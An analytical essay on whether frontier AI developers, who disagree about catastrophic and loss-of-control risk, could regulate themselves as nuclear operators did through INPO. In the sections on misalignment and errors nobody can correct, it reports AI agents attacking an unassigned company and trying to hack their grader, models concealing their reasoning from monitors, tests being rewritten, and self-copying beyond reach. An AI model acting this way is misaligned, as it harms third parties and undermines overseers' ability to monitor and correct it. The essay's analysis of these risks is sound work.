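# Disagreement about catastrophic risk among frontier AI developers, and whether they can share a safety standard

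## Why self-regulation is thought to need a shared view of the hazard

Frontier developers are the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and their Chinese rivals include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Leaders at several of these companies have warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass deaths, the collapse of vital systems or the permanent loss of human control. People at other companies, and sometimes at the same ones, think some of those dangers are unlikely or based on confused thinking. This disagreement matters in practice because no single binding test of adequate safety covers all the developers, and many of the rules that restrain them are ones they chose to write for themselves.

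Scholars use the term self-regulation when the firms in an industry set rules for their own conduct and hold one another to them. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI models once they are in use, describes a version for AI in which the large commercial providers adopt practices voluntarily, set the standards themselves, and enforce them through reputation, contracts and peer pressure. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) also counts the developers' voluntary safety commitments as self-regulation, along with their work in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which they coordinate on safety practices.

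If the public blames a whole industry for one company's accident, every company gains from a safer industry, but each gains most if the others pay for it. This reasoning implies that self-regulation should fail nearly everywhere, but Gunningham and Rees (1997) think it is too quick. They argue that economists, who focus on individuals, have largely ignored what groups of firms can do, and that regulatory scholars dismissed self-regulation too soon. Among other things, they examine industrial morality, the norms of right conduct that firms in an industry share and hold one another to. Rees had already devoted a chapter to the idea in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his account of how American nuclear plants changed after the accident at Three Mile Island.

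Self-regulation is thought to need a shared view of the hazard because its norms work through criticism from peers. When one chief executive tells another that his plant is badly run, the second minds only if he accepts that the problem is dangerous. If he thinks the danger is imaginary, he can treat the criticism as a competitor's manoeuvre and ignore it without losing face. This argument is an inference from how peer pressure works, and much of the evidence for it comes from one unusually successful industry.

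### The nuclear operators' institute

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Rees cites officials who said that each American nuclear utility had until then behaved like an "island unto itself". The Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", alongside stricter federal rules. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists the four themes under which Rees grouped the commission's recommendations: management involvement, normative systems, learning from experience and professionalism. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

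According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), the institute and the utilities jointly write performance objectives, which broadly describe how an excellent plant runs and often exceed legal requirements. Roughly every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people visits each plant to assess how far it meets them. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling, found that about a third of each team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who had joined for that one inspection. Each team spent two weeks on the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two on the report. The plant then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5.

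The public never sees these grades, but once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and read out every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it immediately. At the larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, and a former chief nuclear officer compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

INPO's pressure could also lead to plant shutdowns. From December 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where they found employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and sharper letters. INPO's concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, to order a shutdown. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan to restart, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned it,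 and several top executives lost their jobs. Peach Bottom was the famous case, but INPO persuaded a number of companies in its first fifteen years to shut plants or delay opening them, according to World Nuclear News in *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

By INPO's figures, the typical plant of the early 1980s ran at 63 per cent of capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year; by 2007 the median plant ran at above 91 per cent and most plants had no such shutdowns.

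No reactor operator had grounds to dispute the hazards INPO lists, which are radioactive by-products, the concentration of energy in the core, and the decay heat a reactor goes on producing after it shuts down. But these hazards were the same in 1978, when the utilities still worked in isolation, so agreeing that they existed cannot have been enough to bring the utilities together. The accident at Three Mile Island seems to have also shown them that an American utility could have such an accident and that all of them would suffer the consequences. Rees's title refers to this shared exposure, and he wrote that the industry mobilised partly "in reaction to a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

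The shared view of the hazard was not the only thing supporting self-regulation in the nuclear industry. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-owned insurer, charged lower premiums to sites with top grades, and its board would quickly have discussed removing cover from a utility that left INPO. The federal regulator could close a plant. The utilities also had less reason than most firms to hide things from each other, because competition between them was limited; as late as 2007, INPO remarked that its members were "now in competition in certain areas". Some people give INPO little of the credit. The Nation, in *After Three Mile Island*, traced whatever safety culture the industry had to the protest movements against new plants, and to the extra regulation and enforcement that followed the accident. Jeff Place of INPO, in an interview with the American Nuclear Society (2026), gave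 most of the credit to the utilities' own teams. Because so many causes were at work, the nuclear record can't show that a shared view of the hazard was the one that mattered.

Chemical companies were also exposed to one another's accidents, but they lacked most of the machinery for self-regulation. After a leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, they set up a programme called Responsible Care, which the American trade association adopted in 1989. Using data on the US industry, Barnett and King found that one firm's accident harmed others, that this harm grew after a major crisis, and that it shrank once the programme existed. But *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, published by the Tuck School of Business, reports that King's other research found the programme had neither attracted more responsible firms nor led its members to improve.

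Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* suggests why. The code asked companies to take measures "appropriate to the risk level" and let each judge what was appropriate. At first it had no deadline, and only a hired consultant knew which members were behind. Outside verifiers later checked that a company had a documented plan for, say, a transport accident, but not whether the plan would work. Some firms reportedly resigned when the association pressed them. The Deepwater Horizon commission viewed the programme more favourably and credited its success to peer pressure among executives. That is hard to reconcile with King's findings, which were based on what members actually did. At the least, a shared code and reputation don't make an industry careful if nobody inspects it.

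AI developers may well be hostages of each other in the same way. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry's reputation. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, also describes a race for market share in which the developers' survival is at stake, a pressure that nuclear utilities largely did not face in 1979. The developers also lack a shared view of what such an accident would look like.

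### The hazards in dispute

Misuse risk is the risk that people use a model to do harm. For example, someone with no training in virology might get step-by-step instructions from a chatbot for growing a dangerous pathogen.

Misalignment means that a model pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers did not intend. For example, a programmer asks a model to fix some software so that it passes its tests, and the model rewrites the tests instead. That is a nuisance, but the worry is that a far more capable system could behave the same way in more important work.

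Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its developer cannot reach, so that switching off the original would not stop the copies. Misalignment doesn't always lead to loss of control. If a misaligned system alters a programmer's tests, the programmer can notice and restore them.

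Many developers now publish a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. Such a policy would typically require stronger filters on biology questions once tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a weapon.

Misuse is the easiest of these hazards to picture because it resembles older crimes, carried out with better instructions. Loss of control has no precedent on a catastrophic scale, and it is the hazard whose existence people at the companies come closest to disputing.

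### Agreement on what?

"The developers disagree about the risk" can mean several things. They may disagree about:

- whether a hazard is real;
- how likely it is;
- what evidence would show that it has arrived;
- which safeguards are enough.

Companies that agree a danger is real may still respond to it differently. Two developers might both accept that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and even put the same probability on it, but disagree about what counts as a warning sign. One relies on a high score on a written virology exam. The other argues that exams test what is already in textbooks, and waits for a trial in which novices with the model do better at laboratory work than novices without it. Given the same model and the same exam result, the first would add safeguards and the second would release the model. Even if the trial took place and both accepted the result,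 they could disagree about what to do. One might think a filter on requests is enough, while the other thinks nobody should publish the model's parameters, the trained numbers that let anyone run and alter it.

Companies can also meet the same standard without sharing a view of the hazard. Two companies might protect their models' parameters with identical security measures, one because it fears theft by a foreign intelligence service and the other because it fears that the model will copy itself out. An inspector would pass both companies.

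### Belief, statement, policy and conduct

It is also unclear what it means for a company to hold a view, because what its executives and engineers privately believe may differ from what it says in public. The best evidence of private belief is anonymous surveys, internal messages and testimony under oath. Public statements are much easier to collect, but their wording may not show whether they are sincere. A chief executive may play danger down to calm investors, or play it up to seem responsible or to invite rules that would hurt a rival.

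Written policy is firmer evidence, since anyone can read it and compare this year's version with last year's, but it records only what the company has undertaken to do. Judging the company's conduct requires looking at what it did when safety meant giving something up, including whether it delayed a release and how much it spent, and at what outsiders found when they looked.

The nuclear industry shows that a company's professed view of a hazard can differ widely from its conduct, even under a strong regime. Philadelphia Electric belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) while its operators slept on duty. In 2002 INPO sent every plant a report on the damaged reactor vessel head at Davis-Besse, in Ohio. It attributed the damage partly to failings of safety culture, the shared beliefs and habits that decide how an organisation treats risk when safety conflicts with other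 aims, and called the episode a defining moment for the industry. Davis-Besse's operator had belonged to INPO, and so been subject to its common standards, for its whole existence. Conversely, an AI developer whose chief executive scoffs at loss of control may still test for it because a customer or a law demands it.

### Three possible answers

Shared beliefs may be necessary for self-regulation. The best argument for this comes from INPO, which discouraged box-ticking. The Deepwater Horizon commission described its norms as spelling out what it meant to hold a particular role in a plant and to behave accordingly. Applying such a standard constantly requires judgement, and people who disagree about what is dangerous will judge differently. If this is right, developers who dispute loss of control cannot share a working standard for it until some of them change their minds, and any text they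 sign in the meantime would probably have little practical effect on the points where they disagree.

Developers may only need to agree on practice, not on the hazard. A lower insurance premium appeals to managers whatever they believe, and a company worried about spies secures its model as carefully as one worried that the model itself is dangerous. This view would gain support if developers with opposed beliefs kept the same safeguards even after those became expensive. It is more doubtful for safeguards that make sense only to those who believe in the hazard. For example, a company that thinks misalignment is a fantasy seems to have little reason to halt an expensive training run over signs of it.

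The remaining possibility is that an outside authority must set the standard. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) holds that self-regulation alone will probably be insufficient for frontier models, though it may build some of the infrastructure that formal rules need. The Deepwater Horizon commission admired INPO but insisted that self-policing can only supplement government, not replace it. It cited as a warning a voluntary programme, begun in 2004, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed". *Policing pollution*, the Criminology Research Council's study of Responsible Care, argues more narrowly that most firms may comply voluntarily only if someone coerces the few who would otherwise free-ride.

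*Beyond Training* reaches a similar conclusion about AI. It rates twenty governance mechanisms under four scenarios and finds self-regulation the weakest, with three mechanisms blocked entirely because there is no trusted third party to verify companies' claims. But its definition of self-regulation excludes industry bodies with independent auditors. INPO, which has its own inspectors and a channel to the regulator, seems closer to one of those bodies than to the paper's self-regulation scenario. The low rating is therefore evidence against relying on unverified promises, but not against an AI equivalent of INPO.

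An outside authority could require a company to follow a standard even if the company thinks loss of control is absurd, which a group of rivals cannot easily do. But it would not end the disagreement. It would still have to decide how likely the hazard is, what evidence should trigger a safeguard and how much protection is enough, and much of the expertise it would need is inside the companies that disagree.

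## The view that loss of control is a central risk and development must be slowed

In the autumn of 2026 senior people at Anthropic and OpenAI argued in public that their own industry was moving too fast. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay about machines that he expects to become smarter than people. Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) in November. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

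Taken together, their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Models are becoming more capable faster than developers are learning to understand and monitor them.
2. AI is starting to speed up its own development, which will widen that gap.
3. Once systems are capable enough, people may be unable to correct their errors.
4. Safety work therefore needs time, and developers can only gain it by slowing down.

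Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are large, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they couldn't. Altman and Brockman likewise call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

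Amodei's position had hardened quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, he put cyberattacks first among the dangers, expected biological risks to follow, and thought that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". He compared the regulation he wanted to the rules for aircraft and warned against going further than the evidence supported. He says he changed his mind over the summer because AI was playing a growing part in building AI and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company.

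### Capability and understanding

Capability is the easier half of the first step to measure. In November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's internal scores on one measure and asked other developers to adopt it. Developers start building a language model by training it to predict text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. They then score it on text it has never seen. For a text of N tokens, the score is:

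log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave that token a probability of 1 would score 0. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a score of 0.76 is equivalent to choosing among about 2.1.

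New abilities appeared as the score fell, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning steps. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began appearing one after another in a Slack thread. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be, and he admits OpenAI may not be testing for them.

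That admission matters more to the argument than the scores do. Developers can plot the score's smooth fall, but they can't tell from it which dangerous ability will come next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

There are good reasons to treat the numbers with caution. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders cannot verify them because they come from OpenAI's own code. Pachocki acknowledges that they are also hard to compare between companies. One reason is that companies cut text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are harder to guess, so two models that predict text equally well can get different scores. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Yudkowsky's remark in *OpenAI Shares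 Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out a larger problem. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were almost three years apart but had similar scores, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed that progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, since OpenAI concedes that it tested on a small amount of text.

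How well developers understand their models is much harder to quantify. One of their main tools is reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. According to Fortune (2026), Pachocki wrote in September that this tool is becoming less effective. By November he expected methods of auditing alignment to degrade further and models to become more aware of when developers are testing them. Business Standard, citing Axios, reported that unnamed sources had seen some advanced internal models conceal their reasoning or write misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors.

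The anonymous testimony is weak evidence by itself. Pachocki's is stronger, because a chief scientist has little commercial reason to announce that one of his company's main safety tools is failing. But it is still an insider's judgement, and readers can't check it against measurements published over time, as they can in principle with claims about capability.

### AI that builds AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors. In its full form, they do this without human involvement, which nobody has achieved. But Amodei thinks AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Pachocki, citing internal results, has "a strong expectation" that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

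The published measurements mostly concern programming. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in Business Standard, its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and its engineers produced about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Coding agents have also changed researchers' daily work at OpenAI. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these tools closely, thought a chart of the median researcher's use was the best illustration of how rapidly the agents were adopted there this year.

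But writing code is only one part of research. Suppose it takes up half the time needed to develop a model, and choosing experiments and waiting for training runs take up the rest. Even if AI made coding instantaneous, development would be only twice as fast. An eightfold rise in code per engineer could therefore come with a much smaller rise in the speed of progress.

OpenAI's explanation is also somewhat at odds with Amodei's. Amodei says the acceleration is driven "primarily" by AI. OpenAI, which has published the most detailed record of any developer, attributes the much faster improvement in its perplexity scores in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. The two accounts might both be right, since they come from different companies and Amodei is describing the whole field.

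The forecasts go well beyond these measurements. According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, "as soon as 2027". He bases this on what happened in mathematics and on how often deep learning researchers have overlooked simple ideas for years. The comparison with mathematics is reasonable but imperfect, because testing an idea about pretraining requires a training run, while a mathematician can check a proof on paper. Ideas may therefore pile up faster than companies can try them.

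The pace of AI development is not fixed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary also called *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki says that developers can steer progress and have so far largely steered it towards recursive self-improvement.

### Errors that nobody can correct

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Amodei says the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. He says they also sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored them. He grants that the attack hurt no one and did little economic damage. He thinks it would be a mistake to blame one company, because similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

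He worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People might be unable to undo this because the agents would be running on millions of other people's machines.

The incident is good evidence that today's agents can pursue aims their developers did not intend, and can do so together. It is much weaker evidence of loss of control, because the attack ended and the damage was small. Amodei's forecast also holds misalignment fixed while capability rises, though developers will be trying to reduce misalignment. The forecast depends on how fast defences improve too, and Amodei himself expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. He may be right that attackers will get ahead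 within a year, but that is his judgement rather than a measured result.

Developers could also lose control less visibly, through AI research itself. If they hand alignment work to a model with a hidden fault, the fault could affect the tests meant to find it, and a model that helps train its successor might pass the fault on. Pachocki expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, though probably not fast enough to match the possible acceleration in pretraining. Amodei lists alignment research and building more capable models among the areas where people may need to restrict AI's autonomy.

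### What developers would do with more time

People have proposed slowing AI since at least 2023, but Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had even an extra year or two to work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants AI to be used.

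Pachocki largely agrees. Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate* quotes him as writing that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become more common until developers share safety standards. He says OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it must, but he doesn't think this would be enough.

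This last step rests almost entirely on judgement. Nobody knows how much risk a month of alignment research removes, or whether the first year would remove more than the second. The estimate also assumes that companies would use the time for safety work. A developer could instead postpone a training run, assign its best researchers to more efficient training methods, and end up with a more dangerous model that it understands no better.

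### Careful building, or a limit on the machine

Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders disagree about what makes a very capable system dangerous. Amodei thinks the risk depends heavily on the choices of developers and the societies that govern AI. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his account, whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can inspect its internal workings, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

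Altman and Brockman also argue that humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, so careful training might not remove the danger. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman writes that "AI systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." He wants society to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming.

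A system could share people's aims exactly and still escape their control. For example, an honest system with good aims might run a country's electricity grid using plans that work but that engineers can no longer follow. Before changing anything, the engineers would have to ask the system whether the change was safe, and they couldn't check the answer. If its aims were ever slightly wrong, or if the engineers changed their minds about what they wanted, they would have no independent way to put things right.

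Amodei could answer that looking inside a model is part of building it carefully, and that a well-made system would explain its plans. That is a good answer as long as people can follow the explanation, but Altman and Brockman are worried about what happens when they no longer can.

Under their proposal, the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety and alignment techniques grow. But if even perfect alignment would leave people unable to control a system far beyond their understanding, it's not clear why better alignment should justify building one. If it does, their limit looks more like Amodei's demand for careful work than it first appears. They also need a way to measure the gap between a model's capabilities and a person's. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ, alongside other evaluations. But perplexity measures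 how well a model predicts text, not whether people can understand its plans.

The disagreement has little practical effect yet. Altman expects monitorability and alignment to limit progress in the immediate term, and OpenAI wants the conditions for passing its first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Amodei wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Both companies would hold back a model that nobody could monitor. They would disagree about a later model that passed every alignment test but whose work no human could follow. Going by their reasoning, Amodei would probably favour releasing it with care, while OpenAI would treat people's inability to follow its work as a reason to wait.

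OpenAI's leaders don't entirely agree among themselves either. On 18 November, Altman told the New York Times that he and Brockman both thought giving control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Both men signed the same statement twelve days later.

### The dispute over authority for AI systems

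During November 2026 this difference turned into a public quarrel about how much decision-making people should hand to AI. OpenAI had been stressing human control for months. In June it wrote that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control" and that society is safer when power is broadly distributed. In the summer Altman told the podcaster David Senra that people should "deeply control the future". TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* presents this remark as a likely reference to Amodei. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman named two ways AI could go very badly on 14 September: humans could lose control of the future to AI, or power could end up with a single person or company.

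By November, according to Business Standard, Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, were among those criticising Anthropic directly. They argued that people must keep steering AI development, and that Anthropic was too willing to let AI systems decide matters that people should decide. The opposing argument in the industry is that giving AI systems more responsibility could produce better results if they become better than human experts at science, software or complex decisions.

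Amodei replied on X on 25 November. Business Standard reports that he called the allegation "absurd" and said that handing governance to AI would be a terrible idea. He argued that his critics had confused whether AI should govern human affairs with whether it should carry out particular tasks with less supervision. He thinks AI should not govern, because political decisions belong to people acting through legitimate democratic processes. But he thinks it often should work with less supervision on tasks such as driving, drug discovery and software development, where it could save time and perhaps lives. He would be more restrictive where AI helps to build more capable AI, works on alignment research, or could cause serious job losses if deployed.

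Both sides say they oppose rule by AI, and they use the same words for it. Amodei's distinction is sound and answers the charge that Anthropic wants to give authority away on purpose. It does less to answer a worry Altman raised in his New York Times interview, that control could also pass to AI by accident. A hospital might let a system choose drug doses, which is a task rather than government, because it makes fewer mistakes than the doctors do. The hospital might then let it schedule operations, and later decide which patients to admit. Each step is sensible, but after ten years nobody on the staff may know enough to overrule the system, which would then have authority over the hospital that nobody had voted to give it.

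Amodei in turn accused rival executives of arguing for human control in public while releasing products that automate more and more tasks, and described some of their messaging as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said companies should demonstrate their commitment to human agency through their products and safety measures. The criticism applies to OpenAI, which sells agents for the same kinds of work as Anthropic does, but also to Anthropic, since the hospital in the example could have bought its system from either company.

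The quarrel bears on whether peer pressure could work among these companies. Altman and Amodei both take loss of control seriously, but Amodei dismissed some of what his rivals said as commercial positioning. Their shared belief in the hazard did not make him accept a competitor as a judge of his company's conduct. Nuclear executives, by contrast, got their grades from inspectors at their institute, INPO, rather than from a rival.

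### Critics who think the danger is greater

Some people who work on AI safety agree that developers should slow down but think that Amodei makes the problem sound too manageable. Their main complaint is about what happens after AI takes over most AI research. If that compresses many years of progress into one, developers could soon be dealing with systems vastly more capable than today's. Such systems might be very good at pursuing long-term goals, and people might not understand their actions even after a long investigation. Techniques that control today's models could fail on them, and a lead of a few months over competitors would not give developers enough time to find better ones.

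Supporters of a slowdown could use Amodei's comparison with bacteria against him. He thinks researchers could have learned little about today's dangers from the models of 2023, because those models were too different. By the same reasoning, researchers may learn little from today's models about future systems that could take control.

Amodei's best reply would be that the models of 2026 already do the things that worry people, on a small scale. They attack targets nobody gave them and try to tamper with their own evaluations. Researchers can now test remedies on that behaviour, which they couldn't do in 2023. Amodei also wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, so that developers don't go in a few months from models they can study to ones they can't. If limits on self-improvement held, each generation would be similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over. The disagreement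 depends on whether those limits would hold, and whether alignment methods fail gradually or suddenly as models improve. If they fail suddenly, developers would get little warning even with a gradual approach, just as OpenAI couldn't predict from the falling perplexity score which abilities would come next.

Critics also question Amodei's claim that a halt is infeasible. Some think the United States and China could verify an agreement to slow down together, even if it proved harder to enforce than the easiest arms-control treaties. They think the obstacle is a lack of political will. Amodei wants the two governments to coordinate, but he also wants to keep American controls on chip exports, and he does not treat a general stop as a serious option.

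### Whether the argument serves the companies that make it

The opposite suspicion is that AI companies exaggerate the danger because doing so benefits them. Amodei mentions that people have accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the firms they are supposed to restrain. The companies asking for a slowdown are already at the frontier, and they would stay ahead if all developers slowed down together. Heavy testing and auditing requirements would also cost a newcomer proportionately more than they would cost a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Amodei says one merit of coordinated pacing is that developers could do their safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, which is unsurprising,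 since competitors would be agreeing on how fast to improve their products.

The companies can answer that they have already accepted some competitive disadvantage because of the risks they warn about. Pachocki wrote that publishing the perplexity figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls a "real competitive cost", and Anthropic delayed pretraining new frontier models for six weeks. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, independent assessors with access like an employee's, before any rival had to do the same. His June proposals would let the government block the release of models that fail safety tests, and Anthropic's models would be among the first it examined.

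These costs are real, but they are mostly reported by the companies themselves and may be small compared with the value of leading the industry. OpenAI also had reasons other than principle to pause, because it had just suffered a series of security incidents. According to InfoCom, Anthropic says its six-week delay was not a response to any incident.

Leaders' motives can't settle whether the hazard exists, because they may benefit from a warning that is true. A nuclear utility with a good safety record likewise gained when INPO put pressure on one with a bad record. Because leaders have a conflict of interest, evidence that outsiders have examined deserves more weight. The attack on Hugging Face meets that test fairly well, because METR, an independent evaluator, investigated how the agents behaved. The perplexity scores and the "internal results" behind Pachocki's expectation of recursive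 self-improvement have had little outside scrutiny. The evidence is therefore strongest for misaligned behaviour in existing agents and weakest for how fast AI will improve itself, which is the part of the argument that makes a slowdown urgent.

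## Open release and restricted release as opposing ideas of safety

Amodei, Altman and Pachocki all think developers should hold back a model that nobody can monitor. Other industry leaders think that a few companies keeping powerful models to themselves is itself a danger, perhaps the greatest one. The two views lead to opposite advice about whether to publish a model's parameters, or weights. The developer publishes them in an open-weight release. In a restricted release, it keeps them secret and gives access only through a service it controls, such as a chatbot.

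Publishers of open-weight models usually withhold part of what went into making them, although people often call these models "open source". When Meta published the weights of its Muse Glimmer model in August 2026, users could download and alter the model but did not get everything used to make it, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision*.

### The case for publishing

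Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes this case at length in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* (10 August 2026). He accepts that criminals may misuse AI and that people could lose control of it, though he is surprised that so many of the people building it talk of doom. He says they seek safety by trying to perfect one benevolent system, which he thinks is impossible because no system can serve everyone's conflicting values. He would instead rely on a balance of power, in which many people and companies have capable AI systems that compete with and check one another.

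To illustrate this, he imagines that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer and so wins in court even when they are wrong. If everyone had such a lawyer, he thinks the courts would be fairer than today. He makes the same argument about hacking. One person with superhuman hacking ability could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, defenders would use it to find and fix the flaws first.

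Zuckerberg also argues that open-source software has proved more secure because more people can look for its flaws. The comparison is only partly apt, because a programmer can read and correct a faulty line of code, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights in the same way. Outsiders can still test an open model in ways its developer never thought of, retrain it, and publish what they find without asking permission.

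Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A company that runs its own model also doesn't have to send details of a break-in to a competitor or depend on that competitor's filters.

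Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover. According to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State, he calls "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will mediate everything people read and hear. If he is right, a safety rule that only a few large companies could afford to follow would make the biggest danger worse.

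The French developer Mistral AI has published the weights of many models, including Mistral 7B in 2023 and Mixtral 8x22B in 2024. These releases are weak evidence of how its leaders see catastrophic risk, because a small company may publish weights mainly to win users from larger competitors.

### Managing the risk without a pact

In September 2026 Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, both rejected the idea that companies needed to slow down together. In a post on 15 September, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces in full, Zuckerberg argued that every developer can already move at whatever pace safety requires, and has good reasons to do so. People won't use agents that ignore their instructions, so a company that neglects alignment will fall behind, and a company whose model causes harm faces heavy legal liability. Meta had delayed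 its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking its competitors to do the same.

Huang made a similar argument at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he said that safety is an engineering problem rather than a legal one. He argued that people can control AI systems because they build them, which reduces the need for new rules or a slowdown. He also said that companies shouldn't release products they aren't confident are safe, and that the market would hold them to account. Martindale's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (2026) reports that he called the worries "made up".

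Huang, like Amodei, has some commercial interest in his position. Nvidia dominates the market for the chips used to train and run AI, and a slowdown could reduce demand for them. His view still carries weight in Washington. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) describes him as one of the most influential business leaders advising the president on AI.

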